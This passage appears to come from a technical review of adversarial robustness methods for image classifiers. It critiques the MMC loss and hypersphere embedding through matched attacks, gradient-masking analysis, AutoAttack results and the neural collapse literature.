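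This guarantee covers only training images, and PGD only approximates the inner maximum. If the training attack misses the worst perturbation, the measured loss can be small even though adversarial examples remain. Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues describe this failure in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, a 2020 re-evaluation of thirteen published defenses. They found that many defenses combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, because training against a weak attack does not make a network robust to stronger ones.

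The C&W measurements suggest that adversarial training made the MMC network less sensitive. The average change needed to fool it rose from 0.17 to 0.73 or 0.85, depending on the training attack, which corresponds to a sensitivity of roughly 10 or 9. But adversarial training also makes softmax networks less sensitive, so the value of the MMC loss depends on how much it improves on adversarial training with softmax. Measuring that requires attacks that work equally well on both.

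### Why cross-entropy attacks fail on an MMC network

Standard PGD maximizes cross-entropy, which is computed from logits. An MMC network's logits are the negative squared distances from the feature to the class centers. For a feature at its center, the true class has a logit of 0, and each of the other nine classes has a logit of −222. The softmax probability of each wrong class is then about 10⁻⁹⁷, far below the smallest positive value that single-precision arithmetic can represent, about 10⁻⁴⁵. The gradient therefore rounds to zero, so PGD cannot use it to choose how to perturb the input.

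The gradient stays at zero for much of the way to the boundary. If the feature moves t units straight toward another center, the gap between the two logits is 222 − 29.8t. The wrong class's probability is too small to represent until this gap falls to about 103, after the feature has moved about 4 of the 7.45 units to the boundary. Images whose features start far from their centers can still give usable gradients, so the attack fails on some images and works on others.

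Tests by Tramèr and colleagues are consistent with this explanation. They found that the largest logit was usually near 0 and the rest near −200. Dividing the logits by a large constant lowered the network's accuracy under attack from 24% to 18%, so saturation was only part of the problem in their test.

Croce and Hein found a much larger effect when they ran AutoAttack on the group's ResNet-110, which had 93.52% clean accuracy. The cross-entropy attack reduced accuracy only to 89.48%, while the gradient-free Square Attack reduced it to 35.82% and the attack on the scale-independent difference-of-logits ratio reduced it to 0.00%. Square Attack has no access to the weights, so it should not beat an attack that has access by 54 points. Athalye and colleagues had listed this pattern as a sign of gradient masking. It is unclear why a cross-entropy attack left 89% accuracy in one evaluation and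 24% in the other.

Hypersphere embedding limits this problem because Pang and colleagues multiply the cosines by 15 on CIFAR-10. With equally spaced class weights, the largest possible logit gap is then 16.7 rather than 222.

The group's own matched PGD attacks on the MMC loss were weak because their untargeted objective pushes a feature away from its own center without directing it toward another. Saturation does not explain those results, because the attacks did not use cross-entropy.

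### The batch-size test

The group offered a test with SPSA as evidence against gradient masking. SPSA estimates each gradient from a batch of random samples, so a larger batch gives a less noisy estimate and a stronger attack.

*Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* gives results for three batch sizes on the CIFAR-10 network without adversarial training, at a limit of 8/255. The table sets them beside the same network's accuracy under PGD:

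| Attack on the MMC network | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| SPSA, 10 steps, batch of 128 | 57% | 69% |
| SPSA, 10 steps, batch of 4,096 | 41% | 52% |
| SPSA, 10 steps, batch of 8,192 | 37% | 49% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 36.0% | 48.7% |
| PGD, 50 steps | 24.8% | 26.6% |

Increasing the SPSA batch from 128 to 8,192 lowered accuracy under the untargeted attack by 20 points. The group's main comparison with other losses used a batch of 128, so it greatly overstated the MMC network's robustness to SPSA.

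As the batch size grew, accuracy under SPSA converged to accuracy under ten-step PGD, and the group concluded that the robustness was real. But forty more steps of PGD lowered accuracy by another 11 points in the untargeted test and 22 in the targeted one.

Agreement between the two attacks is also weaker evidence than it seems, because both used the same objectives. If SPSA estimates the gradient of an objective well, it should do about as well as PGD with the exact gradient. The agreement therefore supports the claim that the gradients of the MMC loss are accurate, but it doesn't show whether attacks with a different objective would find more adversarial examples. The untargeted objective was the weak part of the group's evaluation.

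### The 2020 re-evaluation

Tramèr and colleagues measured an accuracy of under 0.5% for the MMC network without adversarial training. An undefended softmax network achieves about the same accuracy, so the gain measured earlier with PGD disappeared.

They also wrote that the MMC paper contains no analysis of robustness to adaptive attacks. This is not true of the published version, which reports PGD results with the MMC loss as the attack objective and describes four matched objectives in an appendix. The released code may have contributed to the misunderstanding. According to the group's code page, *Max Mahalanobis Training*, the attack library uses softmax cross-entropy by default, so running a matched attack requires editing the library by hand.

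Tramèr and colleagues also remarked that much of the paper's theory was mostly unrelated to the defense. The density theorems fit that description, since they concern where training puts the features of training images, not what happens to a feature under attack. Tramèr and colleagues argued that a robustness claim needs a strong adaptive evaluation. They did not claim that the techniques they tested have no merit, and their re-evaluation does not show that gathering features around fixed centers is useless.

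Before submitting their paper, the researchers who re-evaluated the thirteen defenses contacted the developers of each one and offered to share code or adversarial examples. The developers of twelve defenses acknowledged that the attacks worked. Those of the thirteenth, which the paper does not identify, did not respond. Three of the defenses came from Pang and co-authors, so they probably acknowledged at least two of the three results. The code page contains no response to the re-evaluation and describes the method as a way to learn "more robust models without hurting clean accuracy".

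### AutoAttack on the adversarially trained network

The re-evaluation covered only the network without adversarial training, but Croce and Hein tested both versions. The accuracy of the ResNet-110 without adversarial training fell from the 31.4% the group had reported to 0.00%. The adversarially trained ResNet-32 dropped less, from a reported 55.0% to 43.48%.

The table compares that network with softmax networks trained adversarially around the same time. The third to fifth columns give accuracy under single attacks from the ensemble, and the sixth gives accuracy under all four together. The perturbation limit is 8/255, except for TRADES, where it is 0.031.

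| Training method | Clean | Cross-entropy attack | Targeted DLR attack | Square Attack | Full AutoAttack | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMC with adversarial training (ResNet-32) | 80.89% | 57.07% | 43.50% | 49.73% | 43.48% | 55.0% |
| PGD-AT (WRN-34-10) | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| FastAT (ResNet-18) | 83.34% | 45.90% | 43.22% | 53.32% | 43.21% | 46.06% |
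| FreeAT (WRN-34-10) | 86.11% | 43.66% | 41.64% | 51.95% | 41.47% | 46.19% |
| TRADES (WRN-34-10) | 84.92% | 55.28% | 53.10% | 59.43% | 53.08% | 56.43% |

In the reported figures, the MMC network was 8 points more robust than PGD-AT and almost level with TRADES. Under AutoAttack, it was half a point below PGD-AT and almost 10 points below TRADES. The MMC network scored 11.5 points lower under AutoAttack than in its reported figure, compared with 2.9 to 4.7 points lower for the softmax networks.

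Cross-entropy attacks remained poorly matched to the MMC network after adversarial training. For the four softmax networks, the cross-entropy attack came within 3 points of the full ensemble, and Square Attack was 4 to 8 points weaker than the cross-entropy attack. For the MMC network, the cross-entropy attack left accuracy 13.6 points above the ensemble's result, and Square Attack was 7.3 points stronger than the cross-entropy attack. The group's matched attack was also stronger than the cross-entropy attack, leaving 55.0% accuracy instead of 57.07%.

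Still, 43.48% is far from zero, and the MMC network was much smaller than the WRN-34-10 networks it nearly matched. Its size could explain some of its shortfall against TRADES, although Croce and Hein noted that larger models in their survey were not always more robust. The fairest comparison would be with an adversarially trained softmax ResNet-32 under AutoAttack, which their survey does not include. In the group's own tests, that softmax network had 53.9% accuracy under PGD-50, against 55.0% for MMC. If its accuracy dropped only as much under AutoAttack as that of the other softmax networks, it would be about 49% to 51%, well above MMC's. This estimate is uncertain because the group's PGD may have been weak on the softmax network too, given that 53.9% is unusually high for such a small network.

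Croce and Hein's survey includes two other defenses that push the features of different classes apart. Mustafa and colleagues separate classes in a network's hidden layers. Their defense had a reported accuracy of 32.32%, which fell to 0.28% under AutoAttack. Mao and colleagues added a loss to adversarial training that pulls features of the same class together and pushes other classes away, including the features of attacked images. Their WRN-34-10 kept 47.41% accuracy under AutoAttack, 3.4 points more than the PGD-AT network of the same architecture. This suggests that grouping features by class can help when training also does this for attacked images, though differences in training settings could account for part of the gain.

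## Does ordinary training reach the same geometry without being told to?

In August 2020, *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) reported that if softmax training runs long enough, the features of each class gather at a single point, and these points end up equally far apart. The paper named this neural collapse. The Tsinghua group had presented the MMC loss at ICLR a few months earlier. Their case for it began with nearly the opposite claim, that softmax training leaves features scattered.

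Papyan and colleagues trained three kinds of network on seven image datasets, from MNIST to ImageNet. They kept training long after each network had fitted its training images almost perfectly, and called this late stretch the terminal phase. For most datasets it began when training accuracy reached 99.9%. The error can hardly fall further after that, but the loss can, and four things happened as it did:

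1. The features of each class drew together around their average, the class mean.
2. The class means, measured from the average of all features, approached equal lengths and equal angles, with the widest angles possible.
3. The class weights came to point in the same directions as the class means.
4. The network's prediction came to match a simpler rule, which picks the class whose mean is nearest to the feature.

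### The two arrangements coincide

The second property describes the Max-Mahalanobis centers. Write μ_i for the mean of class i, μ_G for the average of all features and L for the number of classes. Papyan and colleagues found that

$$\frac{(\mu_i-\mu_G)^\top(\mu_j-\mu_G)}{\|\mu_i-\mu_G\|\,\|\mu_j-\mu_G\|} \;\to\; -\frac{1}{L-1} \quad (i\neq j)$$

Max-Mahalanobis centers of length C have pairwise inner products of −C²/(L−1), and dividing by C² gives the same cosine, −1/(L−1). Inner products determine the shape of a set of points, so two sets of vectors with these cosines, and equal lengths within each set, can differ only in size and orientation.

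The class means of a collapsed network need not be centered on the origin. Suppose a three-class network has class means at (12, 3), (−3, 11.66) and (−3, −5.66). Subtracting their average, (2, 3), gives (10, 0), (−5, 8.66) and (−5, −8.66), the vertices of the same triangle that the 2018 algorithm produces for a length of 10.

The fourth property also matches the MMC network, which assigns each image to the nearest center. The MMC loss trains directly for the first property. Papyan and colleagues tracked that property by comparing the spread within classes to the spread between class means, and the same ratio matters for robustness in feature space.

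Papyan and colleagues derived the simplex in a similar way to the 2018 paper. They looked for the class means, each of length at most 1, that minimize errors when a little Gaussian noise is added to the feature. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the error rate falls roughly as exp(−β/σ²), and the simplex gives the largest possible β, L/(4(L−1)). This is half the square of the 2018 paper's bound on the distance from a center to the boundary. For ten classes β is 0.278, against 0.25 for perpendicular means. Papyan and colleagues wrote that they knew of no earlier suggestion that this arrangement solves an interesting optimization problem, although Pang, Du and Zhu had derived it from such a problem in 2018.

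### Why softmax features gather after all

The group's density theorem for softmax losses does not cover the ordinary softmax layer. For that case, *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* notes only that the loss gives no explicit supervision on density. That is correct, but features can cluster without explicit supervision.

Whether ordinary training reaches the same geometry depends on limits on length. With three equally spaced class weights of length 1 and a feature of length 5, the softmax loss is about 0.0011 when the feature points in the same direction as its class weight. If the feature turns 30 degrees toward another class, the loss is about 0.013, twelve times as large. A feature that can't grow longer can therefore still lower the loss by turning toward its class weight. Real networks limit length through batch normalization and through weight decay,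 a penalty on large parameters.

Theorists have studied this question in a simplified model that treats the features as free variables and ignores the network that computes them. According to the review in *3D-ANC* (2025), neural collapse minimizes both cross-entropy and squared error in this model when every class has the same number of images. Real training does not always reach neural collapse, and *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026) reports that the optimizer also affects whether it does.

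This weakens the motivation for the MMC loss. Softmax does not inevitably scatter features, and ordinary training also reaches the geometry of the preset centers. The two approaches still differ in when the geometry appears, on which images it appears, and whether it persists under attack.

### Timing and test images

The MMC loss pulls features toward the simplex from the first training step, whereas collapse under softmax develops gradually and late in training, though *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that its signs appear before the terminal phase. Papyan and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks for 350 epochs without the usual data augmentation, which makes a training set harder to fit by altering the images. The Tsinghua group trained for 200 epochs with augmentation, so its softmax baselines may have collapsed only partly, but the group published no measurement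 of this. It did report faster convergence for the MMC loss, which fits the idea that preset centers leave the network less to learn.

Neural collapse also describes the features of training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows that it does not hold on CIFAR-10 test images for a ResNet-18, and describes several settings in which more collapse on the training set accompanies worse test performance. The MMC loss also acts only on training features, and a tight training cluster doesn't guarantee that the features of new images will land inside it.

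### Does collapse make a network robust?

Papyan and colleagues believed this geometry makes networks more robust. For each network, they took 100 test images and used DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest change that flips the label. They divided the length of each change by the length of the image. From the first epoch with zero training error to the last epoch, the average ratio rose by a median of 0.025 and a mean of 0.245 across the networks and datasets. The mean is about ten times the median, so a few networks must account for most of the improvement.

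This is weak evidence for robustness. Collapse and longer training happened together, so we can't tell from the experiment which of them moved the boundary. Even if the smallest change needed to fool the network grows somewhat, it can still be well below the usual perturbation limit. Papyan and colleagues argued that the simplex resists the amplification of noise, but their argument concerns the last layer, and an adversarial perturbation passes through all the layers before it.

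In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a VGG and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using standard training, PGD-AT or TRADES. They trained for 400 epochs, long enough to fit the training set completely, and repeated each run three times. The attack was ten-step PGD at 8/255, with steps of 2/255. At regular points in training, they measured the four properties on clean training images and on attacked versions made against the current network.

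After standard training, the features of the clean images formed the simplex. Random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 barely disturbed it, even though such noise has about the same L2 norm as the largest attack allowed at that limit. The PGD attack destroyed the simplex. When Su and colleagues grouped the attacked images by true class, the features neither clustered nor formed a simplex, and the network classified none of the images correctly.

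But when Su and colleagues regrouped the attacked features by the class that the network now predicted, each group's average pointed in almost the same direction as the clean mean of that class. They called this cluster leaping. They then ran targeted attacks to push every image into the next class on the list, and every attack succeeded. The means of the resulting groups again had nearly the angles of a simplex, but they differed in length and the groups were more spread out.

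So a small change to the pixels moved a feature from one vertex of the simplex to near another. This happened even with training images, whose clean features sat almost exactly at the vertices. Tight clusters at the best possible spacing therefore did not protect these networks from the attack. The MMC network without adversarial training had failed in the same way in the 2020 re-evaluation.

### PGD-AT reaches the simplex and TRADES does not

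Su and colleagues found a different result under PGD-AT. When they trained until the networks classified all clean and attacked training images correctly, the class means formed two simplices, one for each set of images. The angle between matching class means shrank toward zero, so the two simplices converged. Features of attacked images were more spread out around the vertices than those of clean images. A nearest-class-mean classifier was also robust to the attacks on these training images.

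Adversarial training with the MMC loss is meant to produce this arrangement, with the attacked image's feature close to its class center. Ordinary adversarial training with softmax also produced it, without preset centers, when run for enough epochs.

Under TRADES, the features did not approach a simplex even deep into the terminal phase. Both terms of the loss went to zero, but the measures of distance from collapse stayed about ten times as large as under PGD-AT, for both clean and attacked images. Results were similar on CIFAR-100, on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and with a limit on total change instead of change per pixel. Su and colleagues concluded that a network can be robust without neural collapse. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack results are consistent with this, since TRADES scored well above PGD-AT, although the two networks came from different training runs.

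The evidence for the geometry is even weaker on test images. Su and colleagues found that collapse failed more severely on them after robust training than after standard training. The attacked test images formed no simplex under either method, and robust test accuracy was below 40%. Both methods also showed robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on new images declines while the fit to the training images keeps improving. Late in training, PGD-AT's robust test accuracy rose again while the class means of the test features moved further from the simplex.

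Training for hundreds of epochs to reach collapse is therefore a poor way to get robustness on new images. A preset simplex could in principle provide the geometry earlier, before overfitting sets in. This is the best remaining argument for fixing the centers, but it assumes that the geometry improves robustness, and the TRADES result gives little reason to think it must.

Su and colleagues built a nearest-mean classifier from the features of an early layer in a network with standard training. It classified about 40% of the attacked images correctly, while the full network got all of them wrong. But the attack targeted the full network, and attacking the early-layer classifier directly would probably lower that figure.

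*CÆNL* (October 2026) concludes from Su and colleagues' work that, in general, compact features on clean inputs do not establish robustness, which has to be tested separately.

### Fixing the last layer since 2020

If training tends toward a simplex, a network could start with one and skip learning the last layer. Kasarla and colleagues did this by placing a fixed simplex matrix before the softmax. Their ResNet-32 experiments give the gain in clean accuracy for different degrees of class imbalance:

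| Size of the rarest class relative to the most common | Gain on CIFAR-10 | Gain on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.46 points | 0.77 points |
| 1/5 | 3.25 points | 0.27 points |
| 1/10 | 5.06 points | 1.56 points |
| 1/50 | 8.38 points | 2.41 points |
| 1/100 | 12.72 points | 3.83 points |

Neural collapse predicts this pattern. With balanced classes, softmax training tends toward the simplex, so fixing it in advance adds little. Unbalanced classes disturb the simplex, and fixing it in advance restores it. On full ImageNet, this raised accuracy by 1.6 points for a ResNet-50 and 0.6 for a ResNet-152. Accuracy fell when Kasarla and colleagues started the matrix as a simplex and let training adjust it.

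The length of the class vectors hardly mattered. For the ResNet-32 they used a length of 0.1, a hundredth of the length of the MMC centers. With a softmax, the network can make up for short class vectors by lengthening its features, but the MMC loss prevents this. In this respect their method is closer to the Tsinghua group's 2018 loss than to the MMC loss.

Kasarla and colleagues claim benefits for classification, unbalanced data and the recognition of unfamiliar inputs, but not for resistance to attacks. Later uses of fixed simplices have similar aims. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) freezes two layers near the output as simplices to help a network detect images unlike its training data, and cites earlier findings that this does not harm accuracy on familiar images. *Balancing Two Classifiers via A Simplex ETF Structure for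 Model Calibration* (2025) pairs a fixed simplex classifier with a learned one so that the network's stated confidence better matches its accuracy.

Some recent work returns to robustness. *3D-ANC* aims to make 3D point cloud recognition more resistant to attacks by using equally spaced class centers. Singh (2025), in *Nearest Neighbor Projection Removal Adversarial Training*, does not constrain the classifier and changes adversarial training instead. For each attacked image, the method finds the nearest features from other classes and removes the part of the image's feature that points along them. Singh describes the results on four datasets, including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, as competitive with leading forms of adversarial training, a modest claim for a method that explicitly separates classes.

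*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) replaces the inner product in the last layer with the distance between the feature and a reference vector for each class, much as the MMC network does. The paper argues that with many classes and dimensions, a feature is nearly perpendicular to most class weights, so small perturbations can change many scores at once. It reports better robustness for every model tested on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. If the reference vectors have equal lengths, though, the nearest one also has the largest inner product with the feature, so any gain would have to come from the features or from the attack. Cross-entropy attacks worked badly on the MMC network's distance-based scores, which is a reason to ask for matched attacks here.

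*CCAR* (2026) argues against imposing the simplex because it spreads the information about each class across all feature dimensions. Its method instead gives each class its own block of dimensions and keeps the energy outside the blocks near zero, so that those dimensions can absorb perturbations. If that is right, the Max-Mahalanobis centers are the wrong target.

### What imposing the simplex changes

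A preset simplex most clearly helps by speeding up convergence and improving accuracy on unbalanced data. There is little evidence that it improves robustness. Without adversarial training, a suitable attack reduced the accuracy of both the collapsed softmax networks and the MMC network to almost zero. With adversarial training, the MMC loss showed a small gain over softmax, but this was measured with a PGD attack that was probably too weak. Even the gain measured without adversarial training came mostly from gathering the features, not from spacing the centers equally.

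A fair test would adversarially train the same network twice, once with a fixed simplex and once with a learned last layer, stop each run at its best robust accuracy on held-out images, and evaluate both with AutoAttack. On present evidence, either could plausibly score a percentage point or two higher.

This criticism applies less to hypersphere embedding (HE), which does not depend on a simplex. Neural collapse gives the class weights equal lengths, as HE's weight normalization does, but Pang and colleagues trained for only 100 epochs, a quarter as long as Su and colleagues trained to reach collapse. HE may therefore impose something that a network would not reach by itself in that time. HE also changes the attack used in training and the size of the logits, and neural collapse has no bearing on either.

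## How much of the hypersphere gain survives a matched attack?

Hypersphere embedding (HE) added five to six points of robust accuracy to PGD-AT and TRADES on CIFAR-10 when Pang and colleagues attacked with PGD. The gain was much smaller under several of the other attacks they ran on the same networks.

### The gain under each attack

The table gives robust accuracy with HE minus robust accuracy without it, in percentage points. All attacks in it are untargeted.

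| Attack | How it searches | PGD-AT | ALP | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | One step on cross-entropy | +4.1 | +6.1 | +4.7 |
| PGD-20 | 20 steps on cross-entropy | +5.4 | +5.4 | +5.5 |
| PGD-500 | 500 steps on cross-entropy | +6.0 | +1.7 | +5.9 |
| MIM-20 | PGD that also carries over earlier gradients | +5.1 | +5.3 | +5.6 |
| DeepFool | Moves toward the nearest decision boundary | +4.3 | +5.8 | −0.2 |
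| FAB | Looks for the smallest change that flips the label | +3.2 | +1.3 | −0.1 |
| Feature attack | Works on features instead of class probabilities | +0.5 | −0.9 | +3.0 |
| C&W | Narrows the logit gap to the best wrong class | +0.1 | +2.9 | +0.3 |
| SPSA, 80 iterations | Estimates gradients from the network's outputs | +0.3 | −1.3 | +0.3 |
| PGD-20 on the HE training loss | Matched attack | +1.3 | not reported | not reported |
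| PGD-500 on the HE training loss | Matched attack | +0.9 | not reported | not reported |

The first four attacks all maximize cross-entropy on the network's output, and under them hypersphere embedding improves the accuracy of PGD-AT and TRADES by four to six points. The gains are mostly smaller under attacks with other objectives. The C&W results are not very informative, because that attack lowered each network's accuracy by at most about four points.

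Pang and colleagues ran the attacks in the last two rows to rule out gradient masking. These attacks use the loss that trained the HE network, with its scale s and margin m, as their objective. They reduced the accuracy of PGD-AT with HE from 59.36% to 55.25% at 20 steps, and from 57.59% to 52.54% at 500 steps. The plain network trains on ordinary cross-entropy, so ordinary PGD is already its matched attack, and its accuracies under that attack, 53.97% and 51.63%, are the baseline. Changing only the attack's objective therefore removed more than three-quarters of the gain from HE.

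The 0.9-point gain that remains at 500 steps is about 90 of the 10,000 test images. Pang and colleagues report one figure per network, with no spread over repeated training runs, so a gain of this size could be partly due to chance.

### Why ordinary PGD is weak against HE

The matched attack differs from ordinary PGD in two ways. It multiplies the cosines by s = 15 and subtracts a margin of m = 0.2 from the true class's cosine. Pang and colleagues define the HE network's output as the softmax of the unscaled cosines and use s only in the training loss. If their formulas are taken literally, ordinary PGD maximizes cross-entropy on unscaled cosines, even though training uses scaled ones.

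They do not discuss this difference, but the mathematics points to it as the cause. The gradient of the training loss with respect to the pixels is

$$\nabla_{x'}\mathcal{L}^m = s\sum_{l\neq y} p_l\,\big(\nabla_{x'}\cos\theta_l-\nabla_{x'}\cos\theta_y\big)$$

where p_l is the probability of the wrong class l. Subtracting the margin lowers the true class's score, which multiplies every p_l by the same factor. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so apart from rounding it takes the same steps with or without the margin. If both attacks had used s = 15, they would have produced nearly the same accuracy. The four-point difference must therefore come from the scale, unless the two tests differed in some way that the paper does not mention. This is an inference from the formulas and the published figures.

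Without the scale, the softmax probabilities are almost flat. With ten equally spaced class weights, even a feature aligned exactly with its true class's weight gives that class a probability of only about 25%, and each wrong class about 8%.

Flat probabilities undermine the derivation behind HE. Pang and colleagues assumed that one wrong class is far more probable than the rest, so that the attack moves directly toward the boundary with that class. For example, an image might have a cosine of 0.5 with the true class, 0.4 with the closest wrong class and −0.1125 with each of the other eight. On unscaled cosines, the closest wrong class accounts for only 17% of the total weight on wrong classes in the gradient. The other eight account for the rest, although none of them is a plausible target. When the cosines are scaled by s = 15, the closest wrong class accounts for 99.6%, and the one-class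 approximation holds again.

Scaling the cosines can change the direction of an attack step. Suppose that brightening a certain pixel raises the true class's cosine at a rate of 0.02 and the closest wrong class's at 0.05, while the other eight cosines each fall at about 0.009. Brightening the pixel narrows the gap that the attacker needs to close, but it also moves the true class further ahead of the other eight classes. The second effect is larger on unscaled cosines, so the attack darkens the pixel. With s = 15, the attack brightens it.

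As the nine wrong classes become equally probable, the sum approaches a multiple of −∇cos θ_y, because the cosines of equally spaced weights sum to zero. The attack then turns the feature away from its own class weight but not toward any particular wrong class. The group's untargeted attack on the MMC loss had the same fault. Cross-entropy failed on the MMC network for the opposite reason, since the logits were so large that the gradient rounded to zero.

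### What the missing scale would explain

Running ordinary PGD for longer does not fix its objective. Going from 20 to 500 steps raised HE's apparent gain on PGD-AT from 5.4 to 6.0 points. Under the matched attack, the extra steps lowered accuracy by 2.7 points with HE, compared with 2.3 points for the plain network under ordinary PGD. The larger gain at 500 steps therefore no longer supports the claim that attacks on normalized features need fewer steps to converge.

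The missing scale could also explain why, in the CIFAR-10 ablation, neither normalization did much alone but the two together added five points. With only one length fixed, the network can still enlarge its logits through the other, and the attack uses those larger logits. With both fixed, the network outputs bare cosines, while the training loss still multiplies them by 15.

Raising the scale s from 1 to 15 increased the PGD-20 accuracy of TRADES with HE by almost 12 points. If the test attack left out s, the mismatch between training and testing grew with s, and some of the gain would come from a weaker attack rather than a more robust network.

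The paper's formulas also omit s from the attack used during training. If the released code follows them, the HE networks trained on weaker adversarial examples than they could have, and including s in the training attack might have made them more robust. The formulas alone don't show which scale the code uses in training or testing. *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Hypersphere Embedding and Angular-based Regularizations* (2023) accepts that HE improves robustness but argues that existing adversarial training methods were not designed for HE and so don't learn enough of the angular information it offers. It adds angle-based penalty terms to address this.

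The largest gains in the HE paper, 6.7 to 8.5 points on ImageNet, were measured only with cross-entropy PGD. With 1,000 classes and unscaled cosines, even a perfectly placed feature would give the correct class a probability of only 0.27%, against 0.1% for random guessing. That output would give an attack almost no information about which wrong class is closest. The gains for FastAT and FreeAT on CIFAR-10 were also measured only with PGD. Pang and colleagues report no matched attack on any of these networks, so a large part of those gains may be an artifact of the test.

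### The lowest accuracy for each network

Robust accuracy is meant to describe the worst case, so each network's lowest score is a better estimate than its PGD score. The strongest attack can differ from one network to the next:

| Training method | Lowest accuracy without HE | Lowest accuracy with HE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 51.23% (FAB) | 52.54% (matched PGD-500) | +1.3 |
| ALP | 49.55% (feature attack) | 48.64% (feature attack) | −0.9 |
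| TRADES | 53.58% (FAB) | 53.50% (FAB) | −0.1 |

The strongest attack lowered accuracy below the PGD-500 figure by 1.3 points for plain TRADES and 7.3 points for TRADES with HE. Cross-entropy PGD therefore overestimated the robustness of the HE network far more. TRADES with HE had the highest PGD-20 accuracy in the main comparison, but under the strongest attack it was level with plain TRADES.

Even these figures are upper limits, and they may favor HE. Pang and colleagues ran the matched attack only on PGD-AT with HE, so a matched attack on the HE versions of ALP and TRADES could lower their accuracy further. A stronger attack could also lower the figures for the plain networks.

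### Attacks that use only the network's outputs

Pang and colleagues also ran three attacks that have no access to the weights. NES estimates gradients as SPSA does but draws its random perturbations from a different distribution. ZOO estimates the gradient for one randomly chosen pixel value at a time, and they limited it to 20,000 queries per image.

All three use the gap between the true class's logit and the largest other logit instead of cross-entropy. Multiplying every logit by 15 does not change the sign of that gap's gradient, so a missing scale should not weaken SPSA or NES. After 80 iterations, HE's gain was:

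| Attack | PGD-AT | ALP | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPSA | +0.3 | −1.3 | +0.3 |
| NES | +0.8 | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| ZOO (query budget instead of iterations) | +1.2 | +2.2 | +2.7 |

These gains are small, but the attacks were weak. The plain PGD-AT network classified 65.67% of images correctly under SPSA, compared with about 51% under attacks with access to the weights. SPSA and NES both used 128 random samples per iteration, a batch size that had left the MMC network's accuracy 20 points higher than a batch of 8,192. ZOO was weaker still, lowering clean accuracy by only 10 to 15 points. The results are consistent with a real gain of about a point or less for PGD-AT, but the attacks could not have exposed much of the vulnerability that stronger attacks find.

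### The case that a gain remains

Pang and colleagues point to the consistency of HE's gains as well as their size. HE raised accuracy in 21 of the 24 comparisons in their main CIFAR-10 table, which covers three training methods and eight attacks, and in 18 of 21 comparisons under the query attacks. PGD-AT with HE beat plain PGD-AT in all of these comparisons and under the matched attack. But these counts are weaker evidence than they appear, because all the attacks were run on the same few networks. Many of the attacks also share an objective, so a fault in cross-entropy PGD would also appear in FGSM and MIM.

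Their stronger evidence is AutoAttack, which includes attacks that do not depend on the size of the logits. They trained new networks with PGD-AT and HE and obtained:

| Test | WRN-34-10 | WRN-34-20 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 86.25% | 85.14% |
| RayS | 57.8% | 59.0% |
| AutoAttack | 53.16% | 53.74% |

RayS uses only the predicted label, and because it takes a lot of computation, "Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding" reports its results on just 1,000 images. The paper describes its WRN-34-20 result as the best at the time for a network trained without extra data. The 53% accuracy under AutoAttack is real robustness, unlike the near-zero accuracy of the MMC network without adversarial training. But the paper does not report AutoAttack results for plain PGD-AT networks trained with the same settings, so these figures do not measure how much HE added.

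### What the NeurIPS reviewers made of it

The four NeurIPS reviewers of the paper by Pang and colleagues raised several of these problems. One agreed with the others that most of the improvements were "rather minor" but found them "strongly consistent" across datasets, settings and training methods, and voted to accept the paper for that reason. The same reviewer wanted matched attacks on more than the PGD-AT version.

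A second reviewer warned that "manipulating the logits could be dangerous" because dividing the last layer's weights by a large constant can greatly raise accuracy under PGD without making the network more robust. Unscaled cosines would affect the attack in a similar way. The reviewer put the improvement under the worst attack at about one point, called the query attacks weak, and suggested RayS. The reviewer also wanted the gains on ImageNet and with fast training tested against stronger attacks.

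A third reviewer asked for robust accuracy under the union of all attacks, which counts an image as robust only if every attack fails on it. This accuracy can be lower than under any single attack, because different attacks may succeed on different images. The fourth noted that several comparisons showed no improvement.

Pang and colleagues responded with the AutoAttack and RayS tests, and two reviewers raised their scores. One of them still asked why the new tests covered only PGD-AT with HE, when TRADES with HE had looked best in the paper. The reviewer also encouraged equally careful checks on the other experiments, but the published version does not include those checks. The meta-review acknowledged that some concerns remained and called the method interesting, with "an appealing computational cost".

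### Tests by other researchers

Two other groups included HE networks in large surveys of defenses. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) looked for a kind of gradient masking that the usual checks miss. Many attacks maximize the largest wrong logit minus the true one. If the gradient of one of these logits is much larger than the other's, it can lead the attack in the wrong direction. The paper's margin decomposition attack first optimizes one logit, alternating between the two from run to run, and then optimizes their difference.

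Six of the 17 defenses in their survey lost more than two points compared with the best earlier single attack. HE was not among them. Their HE network had 81.43% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and its accuracy under attacks with a limit of 8/255 was:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD, 100 steps, 5 restarts | 52.87% |
| Margin decomposition | 51.85% |
| AutoAttack | 51.09% |
| Ensemble with margin decomposition | 51.06% |

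On the network tested by Ma and colleagues, accuracy under PGD was within 1.8 points of accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 2.4 points on TRADES. In the tests by Pang and colleagues, accuracy was five points higher under ordinary PGD-500 than under the matched attack. The difference may arise because Ma and colleagues attacked scaled cosines, which would make ordinary PGD nearly a matched attack. Their network also differs from the HE networks in the original paper, and its clean accuracy is about five points lower.

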